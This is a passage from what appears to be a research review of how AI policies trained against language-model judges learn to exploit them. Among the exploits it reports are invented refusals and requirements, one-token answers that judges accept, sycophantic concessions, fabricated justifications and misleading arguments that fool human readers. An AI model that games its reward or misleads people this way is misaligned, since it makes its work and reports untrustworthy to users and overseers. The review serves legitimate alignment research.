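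The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek R1's 89.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics questions, it scored 39.1%.

A Llama policy trained against an 8B reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs did better still, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, compared with 92.4% and 86.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The Llama policy's answers added invented requirements to the user's request and then met them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these additions as the user's own. The policies that started from the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the strength of the exploit depended on the starting model.

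Policies still exploited some reasoning judges. Gold reward fell for policies trained against a 1.7B reasoning judge, though less than for those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size. With an off-the-shelf Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge, proxy reward rose quickly but gold reward improved only a little.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning of different lengths. Agreement with the gold judge is given as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and 100 means perfect agreement.

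| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high proxy rewards sooner than those trained against the medium-effort judge, and their gold reward fell further. The high-effort judge produced the highest gold rewards on average. Since policies trained against high-effort judges had learned to fool the gold judge, users might rank the policies differently.

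### Copying the gold judge's reasoning

Liu and colleagues also trained 4B and 8B reasoning judges with GRPO alone, so the judges learned to match the gold judge's scores without seeing its reasoning. Policies exploited these judges in the usual way, raising proxy reward while gold reward fell. Reasoning before scoring was therefore not enough to produce the late rise, which appeared only with judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning.

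Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising the judge's reasoning, and not just its scores, can be critical. But a judge trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning may also copy its blind spots, in which case a policy that exploits them would score higher with both judges. A judge that develops its own way of reasoning would make different errors, and the gold judge would give low scores to a policy that exploits them.

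Both explanations could be partly true. Human ratings of answers from around step 600, before the sharp rise, would help distinguish them. If people also preferred those answers to the starting policy's, then training against the reasoning judge had improved the policy before the exploit took over. Without such ratings, the experiment shows only that the gold judge did not detect the exploitation, not that the copied judges were harder to exploit.

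### Strong exploits without a thinking policy

None of these policies wrote a reasoning trace, yet they learned deceptions with several coordinated parts. Extended reasoning is therefore not necessary for finding strong exploits, even the kind that planning should help with most.

Long training may make up for the lack of planning. Each step used at least 1,024 answers, so the Llama policy had produced more than 700,000 by step 700. Bhaskar and colleagues' runs comparing thinking and non-thinking policies used only about 61,000 in total. The policy could also have added one part of the exploit at a time, because parts of it could have raised the reward by themselves. For example, a judge may approve of a polite refusal or a confident self-assessment. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues do not report when each part appeared.

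Lyu and colleagues saw a simpler version of such progress in their runs with planted loopholes. In four of them, the loophole that took hold first was the one the policy produced more often but the judge accepted less often. In three of those four, the other loophole had replaced it by step 300. Their explanation is that once one exploit fills most of a group of answers, it no longer beats the group's average, and only an exploit that the judge accepts more reliably can. Continued training can therefore move a policy from its most frequent exploit to a more effective one without any planning.

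These results show that a non-thinking policy can find the exploit, but not how quickly a thinking policy would. Liu and colleagues did not train any thinking policies, and a thinking policy might have found the same exploit at step 200 or settled on a different one.

### When the gold score rises for the wrong reason

A rising gold score can itself be a sign of exploitation, which weakens every experiment that uses a model as the gold standard, though not equally. A gold reward that falls while the proxy reward rises is still evidence of a problem, so the declines that Gao and colleagues measured remain informative. A steady or rising gold reward is harder to interpret. The 1.2B and 6B policies in their study had almost the same proxy–gold gap, but that gap doesn't capture any exploit that worked on both reward models.

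The same problem could bias a comparison between thinking and non-thinking policies. If thinking made a policy better at finding answers that fool language models in general, its gold reward would rise along with its proxy reward. The gap between them would stay small, and thinking would look safe.

A second model is only a partial check. The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its weaknesses. A judge from another developer might have caught it. The problem was hard to spot from the benchmark scores, since DeepSeek R1 also did far better on creative writing (89.2%) than on hard prompts (48.5%). Reading the answers was much more effective, because a person can easily see that refusing to write an ordinary essay is unhelpful.

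Tasks with known answers are another way to check. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy on 3,000 mathematics problems, using several judges that did not see the correct answers. They then tested it on five competitions with numerical answers, where persuasive writing cannot raise the score. They trained the policy with thinking off, but the scores below are from tests with thinking on.

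| Source of reward | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2 |
| Athene-RM-8B, ordinary reward model | 29.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), ordinary reward model | 36.0 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, ordinary reward model | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning judge | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning judge | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning judge trained on the policy's own answers | 43.4 |

Reasoning judges can therefore produce real improvement, at least in mathematics. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the 1.7B reasoning judge did better than ordinary reward models several times as large. But the judge needs to be good at the task. The policy trained against Llama-3.1-8B reached only 35.7%, even though that judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring.

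### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict robustness

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. The table shows that agreement alongside which way the gold reward was moving late in policy training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |
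| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| 4B, reasoning trained by GRPO alone | 85.1 | Fell |

Agreement is nearly the same for all the judges and does not distinguish the rises from the falls. The test examples came from a pool of existing models that had not trained against these judges, so they were unlikely to contain the answers a policy later finds. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a trick that appears in one of every 10,000 ordinary answers. A test set of 738 answers has only a 7% chance of containing it, and a single mistake would hardly change the average. In training, a policy that samples 1,024 answers per step would produce it about once every ten steps.

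Aggarwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied the answers used to train their 32B judge. Two judges trained on another model's answers became more accurate on further answers from that model, but policies trained against them scored 41.1% and 40.4% on the competitions, slightly below the 41.9% reached with the untrained judge. Only training the judge on the policy's own answers helped. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model, led a public ranking but raised the policy's score by less than a point. Training the judge on the policy's answers reduces the mismatch, but those answers keep changing after the judge's training ends.

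Lyu and colleagues found that a more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. They compared a small model derived from DeepSeek R1 with a version fine-tuned for checking answers. The fine-tuned version was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned version accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in only one.

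### Judges fooled by an opening phrase

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this kind of error when a training run collapsed. They were training a 7-billion-parameter policy, with Qwen2.5-72B as a judge that compared each solution with the correct answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were only the words "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all the answers as correct.

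They then tested a range of judges on ten empty responses, such as a colon or the word "Solution", across five sets of questions. The table shows the share each judge accepted and how closely it agreed with human graders on ordinary answers (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Judge | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
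| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted empty responses more than four times as often. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. In line with this, removing the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt cut its acceptance of empty responses on school mathematics problems from 88% to zero.

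Asking the judge to reason had mixed effects. When the judges explained their comparison step by step and their answer was the majority of five verdicts, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Neither model had been trained to reason as a judge. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained to reason, had an average acceptance rate of 6% and a worst-case rate of 37%. These judges are now old, and the newest judge that Lyu and colleagues audited in 2026, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted essentially only one of 14 such strings.

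Zhao and colleagues easily fixed this flaw. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled it incorrect, and added these examples to a judge's training data. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses, and its judgments matched people's as well as GPT-4o's did. But after one loophole is closed, the policy may exploit another. In four repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one loophole, and the policy found a different one every time.

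A flaw in General-Verifier, the table's last judge, may explain a puzzling result from Aggarwal and colleagues. In a separate experiment, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on problems whose answers are equations, sets or matrices. When gpt-oss-120b checked the answers, the policy's average score on several benchmarks rose from 13.3 to 31.8. With General-Verifier, the score fell from 13.3 to 9.5, even though General-Verifier agreed with people on 83% of a set of difficult cases. Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepts a blank response to two-thirds of the problems in one mathematics collection. The policy may have learned to exploit a similar error, but Aggarwal and colleagues do not describe its answers.

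Some familiar biases persist in much stronger judges. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. This is a reason to check for padding even when the judge is strong.

### When the policy and the judge both think

No known experiment tracks both proxy and gold reward for a thinking policy trained against a reasoning judge on open-ended requests. The closest is a small comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 everyday prompts with thinking on or off. The reward came from one of two ordinary reward models or from Qwen3-1.7B itself, used as a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. The table gives win rates from AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and the two parts of Arena-Hard-V2.

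| Source of reward | Thinking | AlpacaEval 2 | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Off | 27.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| No further training | On | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Off | 37.7 | 3.9 | 8.0 |
| Athene-RM-8B | On | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Off | 34.9 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | On | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Reasoning judge | Off | 41.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
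| Reasoning judge | On | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

With the reasoning judge, the thinking and non-thinking policies both improved on all three measures. With Athene, both more than doubled their scores on creative writing, but on hard prompts the thinking policy lost a third of its score while the non-thinking policy gained slightly. Bhaskar and colleagues saw a similar split with a weak reward model, where thinking raised one chat score more and lowered another. The evidence is thin because each row comes from a single run. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did the judging, so the scores could also reflect an exploit that works on language models generally.

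The thinking policy also scored higher when the same reasoning judge compared answers instead of rating them one at a time. With individual ratings, the policy finished with 5.3% on hard prompts, slightly below its starting score. It finished with 8.5% when the judge compared answers in pairs and 10.1% when it compared them in threes.

Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter thinking policy on problems with known answers, using a strong language model to check each answer against the correct one. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 71.9% to 81.1%. Real gains are therefore possible when both the policy and the judge think. But a judge that sees the correct answer is much harder to persuade than one that must assess an essay on its own.

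## Sycophancy and persuasion when a model gets more thinking time

Bhaskar and colleagues counted self-praise and engagement bait in their paired training runs, but not sycophancy. The evidence on sycophancy comes mainly from testing finished models with more or less reasoning. Asking a model to reason first usually makes it less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, though the opposite happened with one model and some prompts. When a model adopts the wrong answer, its reasoning can make that answer look well supported. Training on human preferences can also make wrong answers more convincing to people, but the model in the experiment that showed this did not reason before answering.

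### When agreement is an exploit

People tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of human comparisons. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of people's choices in new pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

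Training can magnify an effect of this size. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with a 56% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical one gets a reward 0.24 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. If an agreeing and a disagreeing answer start out equally likely, the agreeing one ends up at 92%.

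The same data also rewarded truthfulness, which favors the opposite answer when the user is wrong. This may be why some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased when Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by showing it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Best-of-n sampling gave less truthful answers with the original reward model than with this version.

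Confidence can earn reward in a similar way, since the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested favored wrong answers without a hedge.

Agreeing with the user exploits the reward model only when it does not improve the answer, and users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets with a grader that took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. A policy that becomes more agreeable during training may therefore be learning something useful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy more narrowly, as the tendency to endorse a false belief that the user has signaled in the prompt. Most of the tests below use this definition, giving the model a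 wrong suggestion and counting how often the model adopts it.

### What a test on a finished model can show

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off keeps its weights and training history fixed, so if it accepts more wrong suggestions with thinking on, the extra reasoning is responsible. The comparison does not directly show whether thinking made the model learn an exploit sooner.

If thinking during training raised a model's sycophancy rate from 10% to 30%, and that behavior is now in the weights, the finished model will be sycophantic 30% of the time with thinking on or off. Comparing the two modes would then show no effect, even though thinking caused the whole increase. The comparison can also show a false effect, because a model trained only with thinking on may behave strangely with it off after so little training in that mode.

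Separating the two effects requires training policies with and without thinking, then testing each policy in both modes. The studies in this section vary thinking only at test time.

Many of these studies also use a looser comparison, in which one prompt asks the model to reason step by step and another asks for an immediate answer. The reasoning is then part of the visible output, and the prompts differ in more than the amount of reasoning they produce. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction had an effect by itself. With the step-by-step prompt, the internal scores of three open models already favoured the suggested answer less at the first output token, before the models had written any reasoning.

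### Reasoning usually reduces agreement with a wrong suggestion

Feng and colleagues tested six models on about 3,100 questions that have right answers and a similar number that don't. Each model first answered a neutral version of each question. The researchers then added a suggestion that differed from the model's answer and from the right answer, if there was one. The suggestion came either from the user ("I think the answer might be") or from an authority such as a Stanford professor.

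The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one.

| Model | User, immediate answer | User, step by step | Authority, immediate answer | Authority, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
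| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, most of all in Qwen2.5-7B. It increased sycophancy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the increase was larger when the model's first answer had been wrong, from 25% to 45% with the user's suggestion. The paper's statement that step-by-step prompting lowers sycophancy in all settings is therefore too broad. The row for o3-mini is harder to interpret because even the model's immediate answers followed some hidden reasoning.

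All the models gave in more often on questions without a right answer, such as moral dilemmas and feedback on writing. These questions are more like the requests developers use learned reward models for. The results are also harder to interpret, since a model that changes its answer to a dilemma after hearing another opinion isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Chang (2026), in *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control*, got the opposite result with one of the same models. Chang gave the models 500 school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer that the user claimed to have calculated. GPT-3.5 gave the user's answer 68% of the time when it answered immediately and 87% of the time when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's rate rose from 44% to 54.5%.

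The difference probably comes from the prompts. Chang's step-by-step prompt told the model to "verify all premises before concluding", and the model may have treated the hint as one of those premises. GPT-3.5 solved only 6.5% of the problems under this prompt. Another step-by-step prompt told it to trust its own verified result over the user's hint. Under that prompt, it solved 43% of a harder set and never gave the hinted answer. Whether reasoning helps a model resist a user's claim seems to depend on how the prompt tells it to treat that claim.

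A reward model could have a similar influence in training. High scores for agreement would reinforce traces in which the language model assumes the user's claim is true, while high scores for correctness would reinforce traces in which it checks the claim. This is an inference from the prompting results, which involved no training.

### Do stronger models give in more on hard problems?

Chang argues that sycophancy requires capability, because a model has to construct a plausible route from the problem to the wrong hint. The main evidence comes from the 100 problems with the longest solutions. GPT-5.1 gave the hinted answer to eight of them and GPT-3.5 to none, although GPT-5.1 solved 76% of problems and GPT-3.5 solved 43%.

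In an example of what Chang describes, GPT-5.1 correctly added up 360 stories written by three children, then calculated that the user's hint of 396 was exactly 10% higher. It invented a 10% bonus for exceeding a weekly quota and answered 396. A policy that could do this for any user would be well able to exploit a reward model that favors agreement, and extended reasoning would give it more room to construct the excuse.

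A difference of eight cases to none is unlikely to be chance (a standard exact test gives a probability below 1%), but the explanation is doubtful. Copying a hint takes no skill, and GPT-3.5 copied it in most of the easier problems. Chang contrasts GPT-3.5's 0% on the hard problems with 24% to 32% on the easier ones, but the higher figures come from runs in which a second model criticized each answer and could send it back. The same table lists GPT-3.5 at 0% with that method.

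The pattern reversed on the easier problems, where GPT-5.1 gave the hinted answer 11.4% of the time, far less often than GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. Only GPT-5.1's prompt told the model to trust its own result, so this comparison is also confounded. The experiment shows that a strong model sometimes invents a justification for a wrong hint, but not that this becomes more or less common as models become more capable.

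### Length of reasoning and kind of pressure

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models concede less often when their reasoning traces are longer, as they should if thinking steadily protects them from sycophancy. The study gave five models that reason about images questions on clock faces, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then had a user push a wrong answer in five ways.

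The correlation between trace length and the chance of giving in was weak, and its sign varied across models and kinds of pressure. This doesn't rule out an effect of longer thinking, because each model determined how much it wrote. Models often reason longer about questions they find hard, and users may sway them most easily on those questions, which could hide a real benefit of thinking. Experimenters could avoid this problem by setting the trace length themselves, as Bhaskar and colleagues did when they shortened and lengthened traces to measure chat quality. All five models reasoned in every test, so there is no comparison with thinking off.

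The type of pressure from the user had a much clearer effect. On average, the five models adopted the wrong answer in 58% of cases when the user flatly stated it, but in only 24% when the user expressed strong confidence in it. Flat statements were still the most effective when the researchers reworded all the messages.

Some models adopted the user's claim more often when the user objected after the model had answered, while others adopted it less often. The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the claim, averaged over the five kinds of pressure. The second column shows the results when the model had already answered before the user objected.

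| Model | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 51.2 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0 | 23.6 |

Having its own correct reasoning in the conversation seems to have helped Grok, but not Claude, hold its position. The gap between the two models was about 3 points when the claim came with the question and about 40 points when it came after the first answer. Islam and colleagues applied pressure to questions about images, while Feng and colleagues and Chang used text, so differences between their overall rates are weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. Rates also vary by subject within one study. On pathology images, Claude Sonnet 4.6 conceded to the user in its reasoning in 96% of cases after an objection, while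 all five models were most robust on the questions about stereotypes.

### Reasoning that hides the concession

Sycophancy can become less frequent but harder to detect. Feng and colleagues examined the reasoning traces in which three open models adopted a suggested answer. On questions with a right answer, the trace most often supported another answer, or none, and then switched to the suggestion at the end. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a right answer, the model usually listed the advantages of the suggested option and ignored its drawbacks.

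This is hard to detect from the surface features of a trace. Traces written under pressure were about as long as ordinary ones, with similar vocabulary, sentence structure and sentiment. When reasoning kept a model from following a wrong suggestion, the trace usually did not mention the suggestion. Searching traces for explicit references to the user's view would therefore miss many cases in which it influenced the model.

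The researchers also measured how each model's preference between its original answer and the suggested one changed as it reasoned. They split each trace into ten parts and compared the model's internal scores for the two answers after each part. In cases that ended in sycophancy, the scores shifted steadily towards the suggestion. The final scores had to favour the suggestion because the researchers had sorted the cases by final answer. But the gradual shift suggests that these models often had not settled on the suggestion before they began writing the trace.

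Researchers disagree about how often a sound trace precedes a sycophantic answer. In one of Chang's examples, GPT-5.1 correctly counted 15 integers whose squares are below 50, wrote that the user's hint of 7 was incorrect, and then answered 7. But Islam and colleagues found that, for every model, at most about 3% of the answers that adopted the user's claim followed a trace free of concessions. Different definitions explain some of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues count a trace that switches sides in its last line as inconsistent, while the judges used by Islam and colleagues would probably mark it as a concession in the reasoning.

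Islam and colleagues then tested whether the trace determines the answer. They selected questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure, and replaced its trace with the correct one it had written without pressure. They kept the user's message and had the model give only a final answer. This restored the correct answer on 79.2% of the mathematics problems but only 31.4% of the pathology image questions.

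The restored trace presumably already contained the right answer, so the model may have recovered by copying it. This makes the pathology result more striking, because the model agreed with the user about two times in three even with its own correct reasoning in context. Good reasoning may offer little protection against sycophancy when a judgment takes one step, such as whether a slide shows a certain feature.

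Most reward models score only the answer. If the policy puts its one-sided argument for the user's view in the answer, a persuasive argument could earn points for both agreement and thoroughness. If the argument stays in the reasoning trace, the reward model scores only an answer that agrees with the user. In either case, the policy has no incentive to disclose doubts that came up in its reasoning.

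### False precision works with thinking on or off

The cleanest comparison of thinking modes tests susceptibility to persuasion rather than sycophancy, since the model has no user to please. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company retains, and varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate.

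In one version, the analyst described a sound method and gave a plausible confidence interval of 72% to 78% for 2,400 accounts. In another, the interval was 74.97% to 75.03%, which is impossibly narrow for that many accounts because sampling error alone gives roughly 73.3% to 76.7%.

The researchers measured the analyst's influence as

(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

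A score of 0 means the model's answer matched the average of the other three sources, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. If the other sources average 46% and the analyst says 75%, a model that answers 60.5% scores 0.5.

Four of the models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights. The table shows how much the analyst's influence increased when the analyst added a sound method and valid statistics to a bare claim that all the other sources disagreed with.

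| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Models can reasonably give more weight to a sound method, but the impossible statistics influenced them almost as much as the valid ones. Pradhan and Goley report a difference of at most 0.03 for every model in both modes, although the baseline of another experiment in the paper shows a difference of 0.08 for Sonnet with thinking on. Either way, thinking did not make the models reliably discount the fabricated numbers.

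When shown only the analyst's claim about customers and asked to review its statistics, all six models in the main study identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. But in the group chat, Opus questioned the interval in only 15% of its traces, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the analyst. Telling the models to check the statistics made some of them trust the impossible numbers less, but it also made them trust valid numbers less.

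The model's weakness at rejecting impossible statistics does not seem to come from preference training. Pradhan and Goley tested the open model OLMo 3 across three stages of its later training: imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Valid statistics had 0.02 points more influence than impossible ones after the first two stages and 0.06 after the last. Reinforcement learning improved the model's ability to reject an unsuitable method far more than its ability to reject impossible numbers.

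The researchers stress that this differs from sycophancy, but it is relevant to training against language-model judges. If a judge has the same blind spot, a policy could raise its reward by adding precise invented figures to its answers, and letting the judge think might not help. This is a prediction, because Pradhan and Goley did not use their models to grade answers. A judge that sees one answer at a time and is told to look for statistical errors would be closer to the review test that the models passed. But the models also criticized every valid claim in that test, so such a judge might penalize honest statistics too.

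### Making wrong answers convincing to people

The exploits that matter most in practice may be those people cannot see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training against a learned reward model produces such exploits. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Because the questions had known answers, the researchers could measure correctness separately from persuasiveness.

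They trained the policy with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. The table shows the changes during training. The last column covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

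| Reward model | Readers' approval | Readers' error rate | Wrong answers that readers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The policy's correctness barely improved. It had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments with subtle flaws.

Training with the task-specific reward model may also have made correct answers less convincing. Approval rises when readers accept more answers, right or wrong, while errors rise when they accept more wrong answers or fewer correct ones. If correctness did not change, a 6-point rise in approval and a 15.6-point rise in errors would mean that accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and accepted correct answers fell by about 5, both as shares of all answers. For the general reward model, the same calculation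 gives a rise of 8 points in accepted wrong answers and 1 point in accepted correct ones.

Three minutes is too short to read the whole passage carefully, and readers with more time would probably have caught more errors. But many users also check answers in a hurry. In a separate programming experiment, the policy again became better at getting wrong answers accepted, though its reward came from simple unit tests instead of a learned reward model.

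This kind of persuasion may be difficult to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity, which had identified models deliberately trained to write flawed code almost perfectly. The method did no better than chance on their own models, whose misleading arguments had emerged unintentionally.

The policy answered without thinking first, and the reward model scored the argument it wrote as part of its answer. These results, like the invented refusals in the runs by Liu and colleagues, show that a policy can learn an elaborate exploit without extended reasoning. A thinking policy could try several arguments in its trace and submit the most convincing one, or use the trace to check the passage and give the right answer. Training one in the same setup and giving its answers to the same readers would show which happens.

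Models that reason can persuade people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and human persuaders chose what information to disclose to a target. When the targets were people acting on their own preferences, o3 succeeded in 66% of games and human persuaders in 45%. When the target was a program that responded only to rational considerations, and the game hid information about the target, o3 did no better than chance.

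Both o3 and the human persuaders won over people far more often than the same disclosures would have won over the program. In the hidden version, o3 also disclosed much more than the human persuaders did. Its success with people therefore does not seem to have depended on working out what each person knew or wanted. That counts against the idea that thinking helps mainly by letting a policy build a model of its evaluator, though the experiments compared o3 with people and do not isolate the effect of its reasoning. If supplying more information and argument is enough, a policy without a reasoning trace can learn to do that too.

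## Developers' reports from large training runs

Developers have published some accounts of large training runs in which policies exploited learned rewards, some with thinking and some without. None of these accounts compares a run with thinking to a matching run without it, so they cannot show whether thinking made exploitation faster.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its 400 steps of preference training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models that DeepSeek trained from the same 671-billion-parameter base model. One of them, R1-Zero, was trained only on rewards computed by fixed rules, mainly checks on its answers to mathematics, programming and logic problems. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models in this training because it had found them easy to exploit in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

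R1, the main model, also needed a reward for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek had an earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favor long ones. This reward model had the same architecture as R1 and scored helpfulness from the final answer alone. A separate safety reward model scored the reasoning trace as well as the answer.

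The policy still exploited the helpfulness reward model. A plot in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, falls. DeepSeek attributes this to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model but does not name a feature that the reward model overvalued.

The plot resembles Gao and colleagues' overoptimization curves, but programming skill is an imperfect gold reward. The reward model was supposed to measure helpfulness, so the policy could have become worse at programming because nothing rewarded that skill. Ratings of ordinary answers from the same run would show whether those got worse too.

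DeepSeek responded by limiting how long R1 trained on preference rewards. R1's final reinforcement-learning stage had 1,700 steps, and only the last 400 used preference rewards. R1-Zero, by comparison, trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. If each step used 512 answers, as in the earlier stages, the policy produced about 205,000 answers in those 400 steps, and rules scored some of them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama policy that learned to invent refusals had produced more than 700,000 answers before its gold reward rose sharply.

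The table compares R1 before and after the whole 1,700-step stage.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

R1 was better at programming by the end of the stage, but its rating may have risen during the first 1,300 steps, before the preference rewards began. Chat scores improved most, but a language model judged both chat benchmarks, and its preferences could overlap with the reward model's. DeepSeek concludes that policies exploit model-based rewards more easily as training continues, and that reinforcement learning on tasks like writing is still hard to scale.

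### Length gaming before reasoning models

Several other developers had trouble with response length. Lambert argues in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that this happens because developers train models to match the average labeler, and average users prefer longer, more complete answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy.

Singhal and colleagues found that rewarding length alone worked nearly as well as using a learned reward model. They also tested several fixes on policies that did not use extended reasoning. The table shows their results for long-form question answering, where simulated judges compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained the ordinary way.

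| Training | Tokens per answer | Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| Ordinary | 230 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Rewards rescaled | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| KL penalty tripled | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| Long answers left out of updates | 127 | −0.13 | 48% |

Answers of 128 tokens won almost as often as answers of 230 tokens, although their reward was 0.30 lower. The extra reward came from length, which the judges barely valued. Penalizing length directly did not work on this dataset, because the policy's reward then did not rise at all.

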